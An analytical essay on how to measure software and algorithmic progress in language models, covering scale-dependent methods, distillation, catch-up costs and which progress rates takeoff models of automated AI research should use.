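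Researchers can also mistake a steeper curve for continuing invention. Suppose everyone adopts the new method, nobody invents anything else, and training budgets grow fourfold a year. Scores then rise by 12 × log₁₀ 4, or 7.2 points a year. A researcher who still uses the old slope will attribute 6.0 of those points to compute and the other 1.2 to software, which converts to a 1.3-fold efficiency gain every year.

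The threshold method avoids this error because the compute needed to score 70 stops falling once everyone has switched. Steeper curves can inflate the estimate from a regression like the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but they can't explain why Scher kept finding newer models that reached an old score with less compute.

### Testing old components on small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the measured progress in language models came from a few scale-dependent algorithms, meaning methods whose compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier regression implies for 2012 to 2023.

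The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. Each experiment swapped one modern component of a small Transformer for an older one and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. The components included the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalization that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training. Every modern component reduced the compute needed by less than fourfold, and most by much less. The Adam optimizer and a newer form of normalization each roughly halved it.

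The gains also overlap. In one version of the paper, multiplying the separate estimates predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, but the measured advantage is only 7.9-fold. Multiplying gains from separate papers would overstate the combined gain in the same way.

In the original version, the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency 6.28-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by rough estimates from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better splitting of text into tokens. The product is about 60, roughly 350 times smaller than 22,000.

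### The Transformer's growing lead

To test whether larger training runs could account for the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 11.2 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model, subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute.

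The Transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's. The Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at the better loss of 4.4. Extending both curves to the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 91-fold, roughly comparable to the 60-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues quote from the earlier regression.

They also trained a "Retro Transformer" with four components reverted to older versions. Its curve was almost parallel to the modern Transformer's. Replacing Adam with an older optimizer hardly changed the slope either. This suggests that the Transformer itself changed the slope of the curve, while later improvements to its components shifted the curve with little change in its slope.

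### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other large scale-dependent gain came from a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model with about 29 times as many parameters on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training text should grow about equally, and showed this with a model called Chinchilla.

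Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change without training any models:

1. Take DeepMind's equation for loss as correct.
2. For a compute budget C, calculate the loss of a model whose size and training text follow Kaplan's rule.
3. Find the smaller budget at which DeepMind's rule gives the same loss.
4. Divide C by that budget.

The result is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

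where M is the gain. Evaluating the formula at different budgets gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |
| 10²⁵ | 46× |

A lab that compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found no difference, because both recommend almost the same model there. The higher values are more hypothetical because they assume that a developer would keep following Kaplan's rule at budgets where it wasted most of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule the developers of many historical models followed.

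### How much of the gain depends on scale

To compare these results with yearly rates of progress, Gundlach and colleagues matched each year to a training budget, using the trend in notable models, whose compute grew 4.2-fold a year. They then multiplied the gains at that budget:

| Gain over an LSTM | At 2023 budgets | At 2025 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 725× | 846× |
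| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | about 2.5× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |
| Share of the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 91% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total for 2023 is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain in the earlier regression. It averages 2.23-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, a doubling time of about 10 months instead of 8.

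Much of this growth came from using more training compute, without new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues examine a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. They find that the advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while the advantage over a Transformer without those layers stays at twofold. The same models therefore show rapid progress or none, depending on the reference model. The historical rate also may not continue for anyone who starts from a current model.

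*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how fast progress would have been if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been about 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months instead of about 7.

The figure of 155 calls for some caution because the original paper at one point gives only 20-fold progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but 155 fits the rest of the paper better. The paper's compute trend puts 2017 budgets at about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the extrapolated gain from the Transformer alone is 91-fold. Doubling that for mixture of experts gives about 180-fold, so 155-fold is plausible at a slightly smaller budget. A 20-fold gain would be smaller than the 26-fold gain measured with far less compute.

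The doubling times also depend on the starting date. The LSTM in these experiments represents a design available in 2012, and counting from then lengthens the two doubling times to about 11 and 21 months. The constant-budget rate is still roughly half as fast, so the ratio between the two rates is more robust than either doubling time.

Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. Excluding the two scale-dependent changes leaves a 2.6-fold gain over eight years, or a doubling time of almost six years. That is probably too long, because it leaves out gains from data and tokenizers. Adding the paper's rough estimates for both raises the gain to about 12-fold and shortens the doubling time to a little over two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which relies heavily on the same experiments, similarly allows for perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018 from changes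 to the core learning algorithm.

### Weak points in the evidence

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the extrapolation extends to 10²³. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", though the gap for the LSTMs alone is closer to six. At 63% annual growth in the Transformer's advantage and 4.2-fold annual growth in compute, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.2. If the true multiplier were 1.8, the advantage extrapolated from 10¹⁷ to 10²³ FLOP would be less than a third as large.

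Another version of the paper includes LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, and its estimate of the gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan-scaled Transformer at 2023 budgets is 352-fold instead of 725-fold. The total falls from 6,930 to 3,360, but the share due to the two scale-dependent changes hardly moves, at 88%. The main conclusion is therefore less fragile than the totals, though both versions extrapolate in the same way.

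Better tuning could also narrow the gap. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was enough to cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. But an earlier study of speech models also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, so these runs aren't the only evidence for the result.

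Data is a larger omission. The experiments used one standard collection of web text, and the threefold gain for better data comes from a study that compared common web datasets. The same study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset. Epoch AI, which credits data with much of the progress, points out that developers have replaced much of their raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Developers also spend a great deal on data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data might make the curve steeper, so the data explanation and scale dependence can both be right. But data filtering can also lose its value with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

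The experiments didn't cover post-training, the source of much of the recent progress. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works better in larger models. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to level off earlier. No one has measured a curve for this comparable to the one for the Transformer, and Forethought doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

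### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. With the same compute, it can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant twofold gain. Later evidence suggests that the gain is larger and grows with scale, which would strengthen their argument.

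Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much compute dense and mixture-of-experts models needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of dense to mixture-of-experts compute grew as a power of compute, and was higher when the mixture-of-experts model used a smaller share of its experts for each token. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token, their formula predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP.

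To check this, Tian and colleagues trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The first model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. The experiment supports the predicted size of the gain, but it doesn't test whether the gain keeps growing, because it compares only one pair of models at one scale.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) also finds that the lead of mixture-of-experts models over dense models widens with scale, provided each model has the best combination of size and training text for its training compute. With too little training, a dense model can perform better. An earlier study predicted that mixture-of-experts models would fall behind above a trillion parameters, but it kept the amount of training text fixed as the models grew.

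The size of the gain is uncertain. Forethought takes a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from the fine-grained study, nearly three times what Tian and colleagues estimate at 10²² FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. Whether the gain grows with compute may therefore depend on which part of the design changes.

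Replacing the twofold gain with a sevenfold one would raise the 2023 total from 6,930 to about 24,000, slightly more than the regression's 22,000. The close match is probably luck, given how uncertain each factor is. The scale-dependent share would rise from 89% to about 97%, so almost none of the gain would come from improvements that help small and large models equally.

### Experiments with nanoGPT

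Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already sorted inventions into "compute-dependent" ones, which pay off mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer from its original translation results. They then tested several smaller inventions on nanoGPT, a public re-implementation of GPT-2, at two sizes:

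| Method | Their classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

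Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the step in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another. Both made the small model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one's efficiency, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. However, the published figures for the larger model are slightly inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so its gain should be above 1 by the paper's definition. The correct figure would support their argument more strongly than the one they report.

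The combined gain from the methods they call independent instead falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size. Another fall of that proportion would turn the gain into a loss at about 240 million parameters, which is hard to believe because far larger models use rotary encoding and similar normalization. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000. Still, the experiment shows that a gain measured on one small model may not carry over even to a slightly larger one.

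It also doesn't test the inventions with the largest estimated gains. Sanderson and colleagues classified mixture of experts as compute-dependent but didn't train such a model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats dependence on compute as a matter of degree. It contrasts multi-query attention, which saves no training compute, with the Transformer, which gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

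### If compute stops growing

Scale dependence matters most in scenarios where AI systems improve their own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought draws two opposing inferences about these scenarios.

If much of the past gain came from using the same few inventions with more compute, progress would have been slower on a constant budget. A forecaster who expected efficiency to double every 8 months should now expect a doubling time closer to 13 months, assuming the future resembles the past.

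The other inference is that future progress may not resemble past progress. Forethought imagines separate pools of possible inventions, each becoming available once training runs reach a certain size. The pool available at 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to the one at 10²⁷, and a later pool could be much richer. If compute grew to 10³² FLOP before levelling off, automated researchers might find many methods that are useless at today's scale. This would make very fast software progress more likely, even though slow progress at small scales was the reason for reconsidering the forecast.

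Measurements support the case for slower progress, while the richer pools are a conjecture. But the 13-month doubling time is also a poor forecast, because it averages one very large invention with years of small ones. The small-scale experiments suggest a doubling time of years unless there is another invention like the Transformer. Such an invention could make progress much faster, since a method that improves the slope of the scaling curve helps more at 10²⁷ FLOP than at 10¹⁸.

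Finding an algorithm that helps more at larger scale may take large experiments. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even do worse than its predecessor in small tests but better in large ones. More compute makes the advantage easier to see. In Forethought's example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, instead of 1,000 times.

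Forethought applies the same reasoning to policy. A proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depends on training runs getting larger, the cap alone would remain effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Threshold estimates are a reason for caution, because they show the compute needed for a fixed capability falling quickly among models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP or less. However, some of those models may have learned from larger ones that a cap would rule out.

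## Why catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier

Algorithms that work better at larger scale favour the developers with the biggest budgets. Developers with smaller budgets have a different advantage, because someone else has usually trained a better model already. They can train on that model's outputs, copy the methods behind it and use its scores as targets. These practices all lower the cost of reaching an existing capability, but only some of them raise what a fixed budget can achieve at the frontier.

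### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student learns more from each token position than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token and ordinary text gives only the token that came next. Many people also use "distillation" to mean training on text written by a stronger model, which requires only ordinary access to the teacher. Such text is one kind of synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model.

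Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. By the usual accounting, the compute needed for nearly the same performance fell more than 30-fold. But producing DistilBERT this way required training BERT first, so if BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT took 3, the total was at least 103.

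A full count of the compute behind a distilled model would include training the teacher, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the student. Scher based his thresholds on Epoch AI's compute estimates, which include only a model's own pre-training and post-training. A distilled model therefore appears to need very little compute, and the apparent reduction counts as software progress.

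When a student model's reported cost excludes its teacher, the cost of training the teacher is usually a larger omission than the cost of running it. Training the teacher can cost many times more than training the student. Even for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its heavy use of synthetic data, generating that data took only about 25% of the pre-training budget.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation saves compute overall. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted an equation for the student's loss. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if a suitable teacher already existed or would serve many students. Even then, the advantage disappeared above a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. If a developer had to train a teacher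 for a single student, ordinary training was more efficient overall.

A developer who already has a teacher model available does save by using it. But most of that saving disappears when estimating the cost of reaching the capability from nothing, because the teacher's own cost must then be included. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) and the European Commission's draft guidelines for its AI Act both recommend counting the teacher.

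### How much recent models save

Alibaba's 2025 work on Qwen3 allows a direct comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought a model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In distillation, a teacher model can give feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt.

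*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar saving. Distillation into a 32-billion-parameter model used 920 examples, while reinforcement learning typically uses more than 10,000. Both comparisons cover only a late stage of training, and neither includes the resources used to train the teacher.

DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models shows how much a student loses as it gets smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the scores:

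| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

If Alibaba trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on as much text as the 72-billion-parameter version, the training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The distillation used about 4 billion tokens, so a single pass over them would have added well under 0.1% to that compute. The distilled model scored within 5 points of R1 on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA.

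A decline measured on mathematics can therefore greatly overstate the decline for broad ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can yield several-fold savings across a wide range of tasks, though it calls the evidence shoddy. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving.

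### Why distillation does little for the largest budget

Anson Ho points out in his Epoch AI review that distillation moves the scaling curve to the left without improving what the largest compute budget can achieve. Suppose the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 100, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and no distillation would score 90. If distillation raises that to 97, the compute needed to score 97 falls fivefold. The score at 10²⁵ FLOP is still 100, so the curve has become flatter, whereas the Transformer made it steeper.

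Distillation can still help produce the best available model. For instance, Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, but even that wouldn't increase the capability achievable with a budget the size of GPT-4.5's.

Synthetic data that doesn't depend on a stronger model can improve the best models as well as make old capabilities cheaper. A developer can let a model think at length, keep its best answers and train it to produce them more quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, as a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes.

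### Can distillation keep lowering costs?

Steven Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data and distillation explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. He credits distillation with most of the improvement in how efficiently models run.

One commenter objected that distillation should produce a single jump, because once every small model is distilled, small models should improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that better teachers allow smaller students. A 40-billion-parameter student of a newer Claude model might score the same as a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one, so the cost of that score keeps falling as long as teachers improve. The commenter accepted this for a student of fixed size, but added that training on a teacher's reasoning might count as algorithmic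 progress.

The exchange suggests how catch-up could outpace software progress at the frontier year after year. If students with a fixed training budget always stay the same distance behind the best teacher, they improve at the frontier's full rate, 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, even though part of the frontier's gain comes from the teachers' growing compute. That rate converts to a 26-fold yearly fall in the compute a student needs to reach a given capability, compared with about 6-fold for software progress at the frontier.

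The rate of 26 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the student would have to keep up with a teacher whose compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. After three years, the ratio of the teacher's compute to the student's would be about 90 times what it was at the start. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities.

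### Whether to count distilled models

Scher thinks excluding distilled models from an estimate of catch-up is unprincipled. A developer who wants to match an existing model will normally use whatever other models are available, and using them is part of why catching up is cheap. He allows for exceptions where companies restrict access, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude.

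Ho and colleagues left them out because they were asking how capability depends on the compute used in a model's final training run, especially at the frontier, and the other side's choice also suits the question it was asking.

Including distilled models hardly changed the main estimate of about 6-fold a year. Distillation should matter most among the most compute-efficient models, but even for that group, including distilled models only raised the estimate from 8-fold to 9-fold with the LLaMA slope and didn't change it with the Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 slopes.

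This could mean that distillation contributed less than Byrnes believes, or that the comparison failed to separate the two groups. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that companies often don't disclose distillation, and that many recent models probably trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data. In his later Epoch AI review, Anson Ho gives data and distillation a large role, but he isn't convinced that they are enough to explain the pace of progress, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

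Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small public language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He guesses, with numbers chosen to fit the total, that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning the software to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Removing the hardware factor leaves a 100-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is slow compared with recent estimates for catching up.

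Another commenter gave an example of a large reduction in compute without distillation. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, reached the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the other two had. The example doesn't establish whether data or algorithms matter more. It also isn't evidence of progress over time, since the oldest family was the most efficient.

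Other commenters argued that synthetic data and reinforcement learning should count as algorithms. That would change how much progress is attributed to data, but not the total rate of software progress, which includes both data and algorithms.

### Following a known result

A developer who knows that something works can skip many of the experiments that its inventor had to run. Published papers, researchers who change employers and the product itself help narrow down which methods to try. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough leads others to work on a goal they had doubted.

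Within seven months of DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It used perhaps half as much training compute but scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. The case is therefore evidence that imitation can be fast, but not that it takes less training compute to reach the same result.

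Reasoning models are a better example of falling compute requirements. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If both figures are right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute to come close to o1 on some benchmarks. It's unclear how much of the reduction came from following OpenAI and how much from DeepSeek's own methods.

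These figures omit much of what a follower saves, because a finished model's training compute excludes failed experiments. Imitation mainly reduces the cost and time of research. It lowers measured training compute when the follower learns of a more efficient method or can focus on reducing the compute a known method needs.

Epoch AI asks whether such savings could let labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute overtake them. A lab can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on their outputs. Only inventing new methods could take it past the frontier directly. Copying methods and training on rivals' outputs mainly help it catch up, although a lab that has caught up is better placed to overtake later.

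Epoch AI sees no reason to expect labs with less compute to invent faster than richer ones. The poorer labs have talented researchers and a strong incentive to be efficient, but the richer labs can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Copying doesn't favour the poorer labs much either, since the richer ones can also copy them. A published method can therefore both lower the cost of an old capability and improve what labs can achieve with the largest budgets. But knowing that a result is possible helps only the labs that haven't reached it.

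Distillation favours the poorer labs more clearly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might have yielded 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Epoch AI expects this kind of training to shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold but not close it. The poorer labs would still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, and the leading labs could keep their best models private.

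### Computation at answer time

A reasoning model can match an older model with less training compute because it uses more compute on each answer. Reasoning also raises the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that turning GPT-4o into o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. In its strongest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Part of that improvement requires extra compute for every answer.

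Scher measured reasoning models at their highest effort and left the cost of generating answers out of his estimates. He thinks this omission matters little for catastrophic risk because a single task usually costs little. In one study, language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. He argues that someone who wants to do harm will care more about whether a model can do the job than about how many tokens it needs.

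Shah agreed that the cost of today's tasks would hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous. But he thought models were still far from that point, and he preferred to study the hardest tasks that are already economically useful, where he expected the cost of answers to matter.

The two views suit different users, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a new model takes 10²⁴ fewer FLOP to train but writes 10,000 extra tokens per answer. With 50 billion active parameters, the extra tokens take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so a billion answers use up the saving. An attacker who needs a thousand answers keeps almost all of it, while a popular chatbot could use it up within days. Scher's method is reasonable for asking who could obtain a dangerous ability, but it overstates the saving for a company that serves many customers.

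### Data aimed at benchmarks

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar problems, even if the model improves little at anything else. A newer, smaller model can then pass an old model's score with less compute, and a threshold estimate will show a fall in the compute needed for that capability. The same practice inflates scores at the frontier, so it widens the gap between the two measures only if developers do more of it with models that are catching up.

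Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. The losses aren't always obvious to users, who preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The choice of tests can have a similar effect even without deliberate tuning. The index Scher used includes many recent tests of models working as agents, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. He acknowledges that this disadvantages older models, but he thinks an index should reflect what people now use AI for.

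Ho and colleagues found no clear sign of tuning, but their test averaged over all models, so it can't show whether small distilled models gained more than frontier ones. It would also miss training that raised scores on both the benchmarks labs report and those they don't.

### Weak returns to compute at the frontier

Better software could also save more compute at the frontier than below it. Scher notes that extra compute may add less and less capability at the largest budgets, in which case frontier developers would need enormous training runs to make progress without better software.

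Where the scaling curve is flatter, the same gain in capability saves more compute. A frontier developer might gain no more capability from new methods than anyone else, but would have needed far more compute to get the same gain without them.

Scher doesn't know how strong this effect is. Returns to compute diminish steeply for text prediction, but he isn't sure they diminish as much for practical tasks.

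## Which measure takeoff models need

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Most include a rate of software progress, and the rate chosen can determine whether progress in the model speeds up or dies out.

### The growth equation

Many takeoff models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With a constant θ to set the scale, it reads

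dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency and R is research input. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation for time horizons, but they counted only experimental compute as research input, while R also includes researchers. In both versions, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.

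Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, R^λ and A^β grow equally fast on a steady trend. Writing g_R for the growth rate of research input, λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore

r = g_A / g_R = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If cumulative research input doubles every year and software efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

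Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The simplest assumption is that research input rises in proportion to A, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A multiplies it by

2^(λ(1 − 1/r))

If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, even with constant compute, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

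Dividing one growth rate by the other is a shortcut that works only when the trend is steady. If software progress is speeding up, the ratio understates r, because A hasn't yet risen enough for the growing difficulty of research to offset the extra effort.

### Matching parameters to measures

In a takeoff, a developer's best systems do the research, and the developer wants better ones from the same compute. The relevant rate is therefore the capability gained from a fixed amount of compute at frontier scale. The growth equation takes this gain as a multiple of compute, so a modeller has to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result. In the earlier example of a steeper scaling curve, they would have needed 25 times as much to match the new result at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the new methods cut the compute needed for the old score by a factor of only 15.

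The fall in the compute needed to catch up is a poor substitute for frontier capability gain, because a frontier developer has no stronger model to distil from and no rival's success to follow. If research input grows threefold a year, Scher's median of 16-fold a year would give an r of 2.5, while Ho and colleagues' main estimate of 6-fold would give 1.6.

Other parameters do need a measure at fixed capability:

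| Parameter | Measure it needs |
|---|---|
| Current growth rate of A, where software makes AI more capable | Capability gain at a fixed frontier budget, converted to compute |
| r for the same kind of progress | The same rate, divided by the growth of research input over the same years |
| Number of AI workers of a given ability | Fall in the compute needed to run a model of that ability |
| Time needed to retrain a model of a given ability | Fall in the compute needed to train to that ability |
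| Effective compute still required for full automation | The same units and reference date as A |

Distillation counts in full toward the number of workers, because the same chips can run more researchers if a small student model does the same research as its teacher. With research input growing threefold a year, the 3.2-fold yearly gain in running efficiency from *The Price of Progress* gives an r of about 1.1 for the number of workers. Epoch AI's 40-fold yearly fall in the price per token would give 3.4, but that price reflects much more than running efficiency.

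In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) reach a similar range by a different method. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that r is about 1.4 for training efficiency in image recognition. If better software makes a model Z times smaller at the same performance, running it takes Z times less compute but training it takes Z² times less, because the smaller model also needs less data. Running efficiency then doubles half as often as training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden lower r to about 1 to allow for this, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that mainly reduce the compute needed to run models, such as pruning and better caching.

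Adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, 30 times as many AI researchers would make software progress only 2.8 times as fast. Having each researcher think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't lead to duplicated work.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish training efficiency, which makes models more capable, from running efficiency, which lets a developer run more of them. Progress on each helps research on the other. This feedback loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even if training efficiency couldn't do so alone, but they think the loop is weak at present. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of nanoGPT in a METR experiment, they found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

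Retraining time matters because a developer can't run through ten generations of models in a year if each takes three months to train. Davidson and Houlden test a version of their takeoff model in which the developer uses some software gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it has to double six times in this version, but their results hardly change.

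### The distance still to go

Suppose full automation would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of a chosen reference year, and developers now train with 10²⁷. If training compute stays constant and software efficiency triples each year, software closes this 1,000-fold gap in 6.3 years. At 16-fold a year, it takes 2.5 years. The 2.5-year estimate is wrong if 16-fold is the rate at which other developers reduce the compute needed to match existing abilities, because full automation isn't one of those abilities.

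Even forecasts that don't model a feedback loop depend on the rate of software progress. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" forecast originally put the median date for artificial general intelligence at around 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that that date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

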